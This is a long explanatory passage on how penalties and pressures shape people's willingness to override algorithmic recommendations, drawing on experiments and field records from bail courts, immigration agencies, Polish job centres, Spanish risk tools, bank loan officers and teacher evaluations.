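Dong and colleagues found no clear fall in motivation under the rule-based AI, but their results do not rule out a small one. The estimate was slightly negative, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. The workers also reported their own motivation, which may not match how hard they would work in a job. Dong and colleagues note that the workers could not talk to each other or to the manager, and that the sample was 70 percent male and 26 years old on average.

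The results of the food bank and Minecraft experiments may be consistent with each other. The rule-based AI in Minecraft measured progress towards a pickaxe, which a computer can easily track, whereas judging a message to donors takes taste. Workers may accept an AI's evaluation when they think it can take account of what matters. A caseworker who knows something that the system has no record of has good reason to doubt this. If so, reviewers with the most information that the system lacks would be the quickest to resent a penalty, but none of these experiments tests that.

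Workers may respond to a penalty even if they do not resent it. Someone can accept an AI manager's low rating as fair and then do whatever earns a better one. A lack of complaints from staff would therefore be weak evidence that a penalty for overriding the AI was harmless.

### Small stakes, short sessions and shared information

The sums at stake in these experiments were small, usually pennies. Even in the Upwork study, the stake was only a chance at a second $20 job, which was 40 percent for the highest-scoring tenth of workers and 22 percent for the lowest-scoring tenth. Almog did not tell workers the exact rule. No participant risked losing a permanent job, a professional licence or a lawsuit. Almog expects concern for reputation to be stronger in real workplaces, where people know their evaluators and the criteria are vaguer.

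Larger stakes do not necessarily produce a larger effect. In the illustrative model of a charge for overriding, the threshold depends on the charge divided by what a correct decision is worth to the reviewer. A doctor faces heavier penalties than a participant sorting blurred photographs, but she also cares far more about being right. An experiment in which both the penalty and the value of being right are small could overstate the effect in a hospital, or understate it in an office where nobody ever learns who was right. Kaur and colleagues point out that money can become the main motive for online participants, who have no reason to care about a decision with no consequences outside the study.

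Most sessions lasted between a few minutes and an hour and a quarter. Office workers have months to learn how many overrides bring a complaint and what their colleagues get away with, and to lose the habit of checking. After about a week, Abel and colleagues gave their participants feedback and offered them an optional second task. Participants rated below the median by the AI put in less effort than those rated below it by humans, though the difference was statistically significant only among unpaid participants. Criticism from an AI may therefore have effects that don't show up in a single session.

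The tasks also leave out the best reason for having a reviewer, which is that the reviewer may know something the AI does not. Participants in the image experiments saw the same photograph as the AI, so they had no information that it lacked, and in Almog's task the AI was right 85 percent of the time. An Allegheny supervisor has heard what the caller said, so her overrides should be better than those of someone judging a blurred picture. A penalty that does little harm in the laboratory might therefore do much more harm in her job.

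Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés for *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which tested whether people make less effort when the AI helping them is better. A direct test of penalties could also recruit professionals. It would give reviewers a fact about each case that the AI did not have and plant known errors among the AI's outputs. Some reviewers would not be charged for overrides, some would be charged for every override, and some would be charged only for wrong ones.

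The model of charges predicts that charging workers for every override would do much more damage than charging them only for wrong ones. After each case, the researchers could also offer a small reward for a private answer, with no charge attached, about whether the AI was right. This would help them tell strategic compliance from automation bias.

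## Override records of judges, caseworkers and hiring managers

Bail courts, job centres and immigration agencies often record both the software's recommendation and the official's decision, so researchers can count overrides in real cases across whole states and countries.

Override records seldom show what the official believed, and often can't show whether the official or the AI system was right. The most useful studies examine cases where one condition changed and the others stayed the same.

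### A recommendation without new information

When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a court employee called a pretrial officer phones a judge about the case within 24 hours of the booking. The judge decides in a few minutes whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. From March 2011 to June 2013, the officers scored defendants with one unchanging checklist, which gave up to 24 points for things like missed court dates and pending charges. They told judges only the resulting risk level, which was low for up to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more.

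On 8 June 2011, a state law began recommending bail without money for every defendant at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. A judge who disagreed had to give the officer a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a law that introduced bail recommendations to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. Judges could already hear the risk level before the law, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if it worked only by telling them how risky a defendant was. Yet across about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without money rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

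Part of that rise might still have come from the information in the risk levels, because the law also required judges to consider them, which had been optional. Albright estimated how often judges had used the levels before the law by comparing defendants on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. After the law, the low-risk label raised the rate of bail without money by 9.9 percentage points. The effect had been 2.0 points smaller before, which implies that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases.

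The recommendation for bail without money covers defendants rated moderate risk but not those rated high risk. Defendants who score 13, just below the high-risk cutoff, are nearly alike to those who score 14, but after the law they were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get bail without money. The gap was 6.5 percentage points before the law, so the recommendation appears to have added 6.2. Only 16 percent of defendants who scored 14 got such bail, so this is an increase of about 40 percent. If the risk labels accounted for the whole of the earlier gap, and judges had ignored them in a fifth of decisions, wider use of the labels could explain 1.6 of the 6.2 percentage points. That would leave an increase of 4.6 percentage points, or about 30 percent. Albright puts the effect between 30 and 40 percent.

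A simpler check supports the result. Judges did not need a checklist to see that defendants with only a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors were low risk. The rate of bail without money for these defendants also rose by about 15 points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame. A judge looks careless if she releases a defendant who then commits a crime, unless she can point to a recommendation from the state legislature. Suppose a judge counts jailing someone as a loss of 2 and a release that goes wrong as a loss of 10, and half of the people she sets money bail for can't pay and are jailed. She sets bail whenever the chance of trouble is above 10 percent. If the recommendation spares her a fifth of the blame, the 10 becomes 8, and she accepts a risk of up to 12.5 percent.

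The evidence that the recommendations protected judges from blame is indirect, since Albright did not observe whether anybody blamed a judge or refrained from doing so. Some judges may have followed the recommendation only because it was in a statute. The records from before the law cover less than three months, so the estimate of the earlier gap at the high-risk threshold is imprecise. The law ran to about 150 pages and also changed policing, so Albright left out the offences for which police now had to issue citations instead of making arrests.

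The study shows that advice can change decisions even when the risk information barely changes and disagreeing takes only a few words. Judges still demanded money from roughly half of the defendants for whom the law advised against it.

Judges can also use risk scores as cover for decisions they already want to make. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges who cited the scores selectively to justify punitive conditions. Each case in which a judge does this adds to the agreement rate, even though she is not complying with the score.

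### How long the effect lasted

The economist Megan Stevenson had already examined the Kentucky law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She compared bail decisions before and after it, so her estimates measure the combined effect of requiring judges to use the risk level and introducing the new recommendation. That effect was smaller than the law's sponsors could have expected. With Jennifer Doleac, she calculated for the American Constitution Society (2018) that if judges had followed the recommendation every time, the release rate among low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, which is more than it actually rose.

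By the start of 2016, judges had undone more than half of the initial gain, according to The Intercept (2020). The Intercept also reports that nobody oversaw how Kentucky judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Albright's records stop in June 2013, so the estimate of 30 to 40 percent covers the first two years.

The drift may have occurred because the recommendations protected judges from blame less than they had at first, for example if voters and newspapers blamed judges for a release whatever the legislature had recommended. Newly appointed judges or a return to old habits could also explain it. A penalty for overriding might have slowed the drift, though that would not necessarily have benefited defendants in every case. It might also have restrained one kind of override that had nothing to do with private information. Kentucky judges were more likely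 to override the recommendation for a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black, and Stevenson told The Intercept that they read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones.

### Judges before an election

The strongest evidence that fear makes people agree more with an algorithm comes from elected judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examines bail judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, and their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

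Judges agreed with the risk tool more often when an election was near and releasing someone against its advice was riskiest for them. Sincere trust can't explain this pattern, since a judge is unlikely to trust the tool more in October and less in December. A change in the tool can't explain it either. Judges under scrutiny might have studied each file more closely and found that the tool was right, but pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the added agreement brought no visible gain in safety.

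### Officers who almost never chose release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to advise officers on whether to detain immigrants it has arrested. Until 2017 the tool could recommend detention, recommend release, or refer the case to a supervisor. The agency then removed the option to recommend release. Hausman found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's advice.

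Albright points out that the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time as its recommendations, so their effects are harder to separate in the immigration records than in the Kentucky ones. The direction of officers' overrides is still informative. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that, while the tool still recommended release, officers rejected that advice well over half the time but almost never rejected advice to detain. Criminal-court judges behave quite differently, and in one setting they overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

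Hausman suggests that the officers' reluctance may reflect their lack of independence, since they answer to supervisors in a way that judges do not. Fear of contradicting the software can't fully explain it, because they readily contradicted it to detain people. They may have preferred detention themselves, or feared only the consequences of a release. In either case, they would give weight to the tool's advice to detain and almost none to its advice to release.

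A single agreement rate can hide that officers reject one kind of recommendation much more often than another. Suppose the tool recommends detention in 90 cases out of 100 and release in 10, and officers accept all the detentions but reject six of the releases. The agreement rate is 94 percent, and a manager who saw only that figure would conclude that officers nearly always defer to the software.

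Agencies can also lower the override rate by changing the software. ICE officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the results from the agency's risk assessment tool in its first year, according to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. After the agency altered the algorithm in 2014, the rate dropped to 7.6 percent. Such a drop may mean that the tool has improved, or only that it has moved closer to what officers would have done anyway.

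In Britain, the Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which migrants' cases officials should act on. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about it, and the Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials had to write an explanation when they rejected a recommendation but not when they accepted one. As with the Allegheny override form, managers get written reasons only for disagreements. The Home Office said that a person reviews every recommendation. Without a published override rate, outsiders can't tell how much the rule affects officials' decisions.

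### Poland's job centres

Poland kept fuller records of a similar rule. From 2014, counsellors at its public job centres used a 24-question computer test to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, and the counsellor entered the rest during an interview. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which shut them out of most training and job programmes.

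A counsellor could change the profile the system assigned, but only by typing a justification. The system also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered all such changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, and that 49.3 percent of counsellors had used the option at least once. Both figures can be true because there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, and 0.58 percent of 234 is between one and two changes.

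Counsellors had little time to write the justification. The average profiling interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, so a justification that took three minutes to write would have lengthened the job by more than half. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska name the time it took and the possibility of ministerial inspection among the reasons counsellors avoided it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas, lists lack of time first and adds that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

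In the government's evaluation, 44 percent of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The answers came from offices, not from counsellors deciding individual cases, so they don't prove that a counsellor was reluctant to leave any particular profile unchanged. But when so many offices thought the tool useless, an override rate below 1 percent is much better evidence that counsellors were deterred from overriding it than that they trusted it.

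Some counsellors also disagreed by steering the profile through their choice of which fixed answers matched what the person had told them. The software counted these profiles as unchanged.

Counsellors risked a reprimand for changing a profile, while unemployed people were harmed by wrong profiles and had no right to appeal them. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the profiling system in 2018 because it found that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the system used. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019. In *How Context Matters* (2025), a later study of the same service, Sztandar-Sztanderska groups the influences on caseworkers' oversight into policy, organisation, professional standards and technology, and argues that research has focused too much on the limits of human attention.

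### Spain's prison and police scores

Prisons in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, harm themselves or break the terms of a temporary release. Staff interview each inmate at least every six months and enter answers on up to 43 risk factors. About a hundred employees, known as validators, then confirm or change the resulting risk level. Euronews (2024) reports that the outcome is used in decisions on leave, transfers and parole, and had directly affected about 7,713 people as of 2022.

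An official in the Catalan justice department told AlgorithmWatch that validators reach the same result as the RisCanvi algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more" (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that staff mostly seem to accept the result by default.

The match alone does not establish that. The software calculates the risk level from answers supplied by the same staff or their close colleagues, so a validator who agrees with the answers has good reason to agree with the level. Validators also can't easily catch the tool's mistakes. An official report from 2014 gave the tool a sensitivity of 77 percent, meaning that it had rated 77 of every 100 reoffenders as medium or high risk. It had also given one of those ratings to 43 of every 100 people who did not reoffend. Because reoffending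 was rare, more than four in five of the people rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. But an inmate with an 18 percent chance of reoffending may deserve a medium rating even though he probably won't reoffend, and a validator can't know in advance who will reoffend any more than the software can.

AlgorithmWatch describes no extra form or sanction for validators who depart from the algorithm's result, so the Catalan figures are weaker evidence of a penalty than the Polish ones. It is clearer who is responsible for the result. Validators rarely change it, but it is legally their decision. Spanish judges treat the prison administration as the real decision-maker, which makes it very difficult for an inmate to challenge the algorithm's output.

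Spanish police use another system, VioGén, for victims of domestic violence. An officer asks the woman a fixed set of questions, and the software rates her risk of further abuse on a scale that, until recently, ran from negligible to extreme. Women rated medium risk or higher have a right to police protection. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, officers can raise the rating but not lower it, which is another kind of asymmetric rule.

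Spanish police officers leave VioGén's risk rating unchanged in about 95 percent of cases. The figure appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Officials also gave it to the New York Times for an article that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). These sources may not be independent, because AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same number to a 2014 study.

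When police raise a woman's risk rating to medium, a busy station must find officers to protect her. According to a passage from the Eticas audit reproduced in the AI Incident Database, police raised ratings even less often when they felt overworked. This suggests that workload is one cause of the low rate of increases, although the auditors say their sample of victims and lawyers was not representative.

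Cases where officers should have raised the risk rating are easier to find in VioGén than in most systems, because some of the women were later harmed. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk reported further abuse. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 of those killings and found that 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives this as 55 of 247, which understates the proportion because the review covered only 98 of the deaths.

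Public criticism centred on the system, and in January 2025 the government announced a major overhaul, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new version removes the "no risk" category and requires officers to collect information about the woman's circumstances that the old questionnaire missed. Sanz Gallardo describes the changes as an attempt to give officers more room for judgement. Whether officers use it may depend on whether they get more time.

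### Wrong scores in child protection

Outsiders can only guess which results staff in Spain and Poland should have overridden. A software fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a better test. For a time, the county's screening tool miscalculated some families' scores, and call staff did not know which ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been.

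Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They still used other information, including what the caller had told them. If they had simply trusted the tool, or been too afraid to contradict it, they would have followed correct and incorrect scores equally often.

This is compatible with the strategic compliance that staff in the same county described in interviews, if the penalty led them to override only when they had stronger grounds. The natural experiment shows that staff caught some errors, but not how many more they would have caught without the penalty.

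In *Better Together?* (2025), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a trial of a similar tool in which child-protection teams saw risk scores for a randomly chosen group of families. Fewer children in those families later went to hospital with injuries. The teams did not achieve this by investigating the children with the highest scores, and Grimon and Mills conclude that staff using the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

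Grading these teams on agreement with the tool would have marked them down for the decisions behind that improvement. The trial shows that a tool can be useful to people who often depart from its advice, but it did not vary any penalty, so it can't show what effect such grading would have had.

### When overriding makes decisions worse

Other override records favour the algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. The tool's advice influenced the judges, since release rates fell sharply at the score where it switched from release to detention. But they often overrode it, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

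Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate it to evaluate the judges' overrides. They compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that strict judges did not look better merely because they jailed more people. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random.

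The comparison assumes that judges are trying to do what the law tells them, which is to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. A judge who cared about something else, such as the seriousness of a possible crime, could do badly on this measure even if she achieved her own aims. The assumption is reasonable here because the rules forbid bail judges from pursuing other aims.

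*Discretion in Hiring*, by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), followed 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could still hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available, which the paper calls an exception.

After the test was introduced, new hires stayed about 15 percent longer in jobs where turnover was costly. Managers who overrode the test more often saw a smaller gain. Their hires left sooner than those of other managers with similar applicants.

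Managers who overrode the hiring test most often had worse results, which suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistaken confidence. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired people at least as good, because a manager with nothing to add could always follow the test. However, the main measure was how long people stayed, so a manager who was hiring for some other quality may have looked worse than she was.

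Neither the judges nor the hiring managers were penalised for overriding, so these studies measure how well people override without that pressure. They support the case for discouraging overrides where most of them are bad, but not for a uniform penalty, because it would also fall on the best tenth of the judges, who did at least as well as the algorithm when they overrode it.

Overrides can raise profits where the software lacks information, even when they lower profits overall. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, worked with a retailer of replacement car parts that let merchants override its software's stocking decisions for some products and not for others. The overrides cut profitability by nearly 6 percent overall, but raised it for products whose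 sales were still growing. A merchant may know that a newer part is about to sell well before the sales figures show it. For an old part, the software has years of records, so the merchant has little to add.

Warehouse workers sometimes override software for reasons unrelated to whether its advice is correct. At warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, software told packers which box to use for each order. Jiankun Sun, Dennis Zhang, Haoyuan Hu and Jan Van Mieghem found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022) that packers often switched to a larger box because squeezing goods into a tight one takes time. The researchers predicted which orders would lead packers to switch and had the software suggest a larger box from the start. Packers then overrode the software less and packed those orders faster. Fining packers for switching would also have reduced overrides,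 but packing would have stayed slow.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each possible cause of a low override rate predicts something different when one part of the arrangement changes.

| If staff rarely override because | Overrides of outputs known to be wrong | Effect of removing the penalty | Effect of allowing more time | Private opinion of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool is good and they check it | Common | Little | Little | It is wrong |
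| They trust it too much | Rare | Little | Little | It is right |
| They fear the penalty | Rare | Overrides rise | Little | It is wrong |
| They have no time to check | Rare | Little | Overrides rise | No opinion, or it is right |

The categories overlap in practice. A form that takes ten minutes, as in Poland, both penalises staff and leaves them short of time. Staff who have stopped checking because of a penalty fit the second row of the table better than the third.

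Agencies could run most of these comparisons themselves, but they would need to design them carefully. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, criticise trials that randomise case by case and assume that a judge treats each case separately. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, for example, a single judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases.

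A judge who wants to be consistent may ignore a score that she sees in only half her cases but rely on it once it appears in every file. If she follows scores only when more than 60 percent of her cases have one, a trial that shows her scores in 50 percent would find no effect, even though the tool would have a large effect once the county adopted it for every case. Raji and Liu also model how a judge may follow the tool less as it labels more people high risk, because she has limited capacity to respond, or as she sees it make more mistakes.

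The same problem would affect a trial of penalties. If an agency stopped requiring a written justification for overrides in every second case, a counsellor who had spent years avoiding overrides would probably keep avoiding them in all cases. The agency would learn more by dropping the requirement entirely for some counsellors, keeping it for others, and waiting until the first group believed that nobody was counting their overrides.

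## Evidence of workers adjusting inputs and ratings to fit the score

Workers who supply a system's data can influence its output without overriding it, as some of the Polish counsellors did. Workers who give their own rating alongside the system's score can also avoid a recorded disagreement by changing that rating. Both practices raise the agreement rate, but altered inputs leave false data in the records, and altered ratings deprive the organisation of a second opinion.

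In the illustrative model of an override penalty, a right decision is worth S to a reviewer and she loses d when she overrides. Suppose she can also get the result she wants by adjusting an input, at a loss of a, which mostly reflects the risk that somebody notices. Her threshold is 1/2 + d/(2S) for overriding and 1/2 + a/(2S) for adjusting an input. If S is 10, d is 4 and a is 1, she has to be 70 percent sure she is right to override but only 55 percent sure to adjust an input. She therefore never overrides, and doubling the override penalty would not change what she does.

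If one outcome also earns her a commission, g, worth 6, her threshold for adjusting an input becomes 1/2 + (a − g)/(2S), or a 25 percent chance that the system is wrong. She therefore alters the data even when she is 70 percent sure that the system is right. The altered record looks the same whether a worker believed the system was wrong and wanted to get a client the right result, or was gaming the system for her own benefit and may have believed it was right.

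### Loan officers at the cut-off

The most detailed evidence comes from a large European bank. Software rated each application for a consumer loan from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating combined an outside credit score, personal details such as age, the customer's history with the bank, and a financial score based on income, costs, assets and debts. The software automatically rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off. Loan officers could not reverse a rejection, but they could change the data and ask for a new rating.

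In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied all 242,011 applications that 5,634 officers handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's official records kept only the last rating for each application, but a little-used risk management system had stored every rating attempt, and officers were generally unaware of it.

Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether customers repaid them. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least once a week. The average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times the extra fee for a rating one step better, so officers gained far more from getting an application over the cut-off than from improving its rating further. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because it was worried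 about the economy, but it left the officers' targets unchanged.

In May 2009 an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and an income of €1,900 a month. Its rating was 12, so the software rejected it. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which brought the rating to 11. The officer then rejected the loan manually and corrected the debts to €19,000, but the application failed again. Finally, the officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

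Officers made more attempts when an application first failed. While the cut-off was 14, applications that first scored 14 passed and averaged 2.09 attempts, while those that first scored 15 failed and averaged 3.23. After the bank moved the cut-off to 11, applications that first scored 11 averaged 1.93 attempts and those that first scored 12 averaged 2.76. Officers mostly made fewer attempts than before on applications that first scored 15 or worse, which were now far from passing.

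Ratings improved by an average of 0.6 of a step between the first and last attempts for applications that had failed at first, compared with 0.02 for those that had passed. The financial score, which depends largely on figures the officer types in, changed significantly, while the outside credit score and the other components did not.

### Correcting mistakes or inventing figures

Officers might have been fixing honest mistakes, since a rejection is a good reason to check whether a debt was entered twice. Berg and his colleagues reasoned that, if this were the explanation, loans with many attempts should be no riskier than other loans with the same final rating. To test this, they compared the shares of each group that defaulted within a year.

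| Loans | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All, while the cut-off was 14 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Rated 14, while the cut-off was 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| All, after the cut-off moved to 11 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Rated 11, after the cut-off moved to 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

People with complicated finances might need more corrections and also default more often. That could explain the gap across all loans, but not why the gap within individual ratings was statistically significant only at the cut-off. Two steps better than the cut-off, where a loan would have passed anyway, the gap was about half a point in the first period and slightly negative in the second.

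Other details point to manipulation. Loans defaulted more often when the officer had made the attempts quickly, and when recorded debts or costs had fallen between attempts. Officers needed documents to support a higher income, but the paperwork was less likely to contradict lower debts or costs. The first rating predicted default better than the change in rating did, so the later figures added little information.

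The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that manipulation was widespread among officers and lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. The bank would have had trouble noticing this in its official records. The software rated 20 percent of all attempts below the cut-off, but only 13 percent of final attempts. If the bank had used the final records to improve its model, it would have been relying on invented debt figures.

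These officers faced no penalty for disagreeing with the software, because they had no way to override it. They were motivated by pay for volume, and an override option would probably have served that motive just as well. *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) isolates the effect of pay more directly, using a company experiment that moved loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Officers made 31 percent more loans, the loans were 15 percent larger, and defaults rose by 28 percent. A bank that wants accurate inputs therefore has to consider what it pays people for as well as how strictly it controls the final decision.

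### Principals and value-added scores in Tennessee

School principals in several American states rated teachers by watching lessons, while a statistical model used pupils' test results to estimate the same teachers' "value added", meaning how much they contributed to pupils' progress. Principals could change their own ratings but not the model's score.

Tennessee introduced such a system statewide in 2011. *Tennessee Teacher-Observation Scores Inflated* (Sawchuk, 2012) reports that in the first year, 16 percent of teachers got the lowest of five levels for their pupils' growth, but observers gave that level to only 0.2 percent. The state education department concluded that principals were too generous. Its commissioner, Kevin Huffman, said that in a small community the principal might sit one pew away from the teacher at church. A teachers' union official suggested that the value-added scores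 might be wrong instead.

The department recommended that evaluators whose scores deviated significantly from value-added results repeat a four-day course in rating lessons. Education First (2015) describes a state tool that compared evaluators' scores with projected scores and growth data, and calls it a critical check on how the system was working. Retraining is a mild penalty, but a principal could receive it for correctly rating a teacher whose value-added score was wrong.

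The Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher and Administrator Evaluation in Tennessee* (2015) reports that classroom observation ratings and growth scores had moved closer together over three years. The department did not expect them to match perfectly, but it took the closer link as a sign that evaluators were improving and teachers were getting more accurate feedback. That may be true, but the ratings would also have moved closer if principals checked a teacher's last growth score before rating their teaching. Principals would often have known the score, because evaluators had to observe teachers with low growth scores more often.

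The department's figures suggest that principals moved towards the model's scores mainly when those scores were high. Between 2011–12 and 2013–14, the share of teachers who got the top level from observers rose from 23.2 to 31.5 percent. The share who got either of the bottom two levels rose only from 2.4 to 3.1 percent, although the model put more than a quarter of teachers in those levels in 2013–14. Agreeing with a high score is more comfortable than agreeing with a low one, which means telling a colleague that she is failing. The prospect of a four-day course did not persuade many principals to do that.

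The state later wrote the comparison into formal rules. The Tennessee State Board of Education's *Teacher and Administrator Evaluation Policy* (2020), a text that went before the board that February, counted a rating as out of range if it differed from the teacher's growth score by three or more levels. The 10 percent of schools with the most out-of-range ratings had to undergo training, and a district where 20 percent or more of ratings were out of range lost some of its freedom over how it ran evaluations. A principal who thought a teacher with a growth score of 1 deserved a 4 could keep the rating in range by giving her a 3.

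By May 2023 the wording was softer. The Tennessee State Board of Education's *Educator Evaluation Policy* (2023) compares the average of all an observer's ratings with the average growth score of the same teachers. Suppose a principal rates five teachers 4, 4, 3, 4 and 5, and their growth scores are 1, 4, 5, 3 and 5. The first teacher would have been out of range under the 2020 text. Under the newer rule the averages are 4.0 and 3.6, so the principal can disagree with the first teacher's growth score without consequence. The policy adds that training "shall not require or imply" that individual ratings must match growth data, and the *Educator Evaluation Policy* (2026) includes the same sentence.

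A rule that compares averages lets observers use private information about one teacher, but it catches very little. On a five-level scale, it applies only when an observer's average is something like 4.5 and the growth average is 1.5. A principal who overrates half the staff and underrates the other half passes easily.

### Houston

Houston attached heavier consequences to its value-added scores. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) reports that pupils' performance counted for half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The district defined teachers with scores of −2 or lower as ineffective, and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It also judged principals on whether the district met that goal. Principals who defended low-scoring teachers were therefore working against a target in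 their own appraisals.

The teachers' union sued, alleging that the district required supervisors to match their classroom ratings to the value-added scores. According to African-American News & Issues, the union also alleged that the district pressed administrators to "manufacture deficiencies" in the work of teachers with low scores. Myla Van Duyn, a biology teacher, said that her observation scores had been lowered to match her value-added score. The district denied having such a policy.

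The court found enough evidence for a genuine dispute about whether the district had a policy of aligning teachers' ratings with their scores. It still dismissed the claim that this policy denied teachers equal protection of the law, because it did not see how the policy sorted teachers into classes. The union's strongest claim concerned secrecy. A private company calculated the scores with software it would not disclose, the district did not check them, and teachers had no means of showing that their scores were wrong. The court let that claim go to trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). No court decided whether principals had changed ratings because they were told to.

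If principals adjusted their classroom ratings to match the value-added score, that score counted for more than the district's formula implied. In a simplified appraisal where a growth score and a classroom rating each count for half, a teacher with a growth score of 1 and a rating of 4 gets 2.5. If her principal lowers the rating to 1 to match, she gets 1, and the growth score has determined the whole result. An error in the growth score would then also affect the rating, the one measure that might have exposed it. The court noted that an error of a hundredth of a point could move a teacher into another category, and that the district would not promptly correct a mistake even after finding one.

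### Labels that match the expected answer

Data workers label images and text for training AI systems, and content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. An employer that buys thousands of these judgements cannot check each one, so it may mix in items with predetermined answers, or compare each worker's answer with the majority answer from others who saw the same item. On crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a customer can reject work without paying for it and exclude people with low approval rates from later tasks.

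Either method penalises a worker who is right when the reference is wrong. For example, a moderator who must match 95 percent of the reference answers to keep her access can miss only one of 20 check items. If two of the reference answers are wrong and she judges all 20 items correctly, she scores 90 percent and loses access. When an AI model has supplied the reference answers, her score measures only how often she agrees with that model.

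Majority scoring gives a moderator a reason to predict her colleagues' ratings instead of judging the post. For example, a post may contain a joke in a dialect that she speaks and two other moderators do not. She is sure the joke is harmless, but she expects each of them to have an 80 percent chance of flagging it. If she answers honestly, she has a 36 percent chance of being in the majority, because at least one of them must also pass it. If she flags it, her chance is 96 percent. Her certainty about the joke does not affect either number. The more her knowledge differs from her colleagues', the more using it lowers her expected score, and a client who sees three matching flags will take them for a reliable label.

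Match rates cannot show how often workers guess, because a guess that matches the reference is recorded the same way as a sincere answer. The image-sorting experiment with a flat bonus is partly similar, because its participants copied the AI's answer once copying paid better. Reference items catch people who click at random, but they work badly on disputed cases, where an employer most needs an honest minority opinion.

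### Counting how much AI people use

Some technology companies now measure how much AI their staff use, usually in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads or writes. Employees have responded by "tokenmaxxing", or running up their totals. Fortune (2026) reported in May, citing the Financial Times, that Amazon employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a usage leaderboard.

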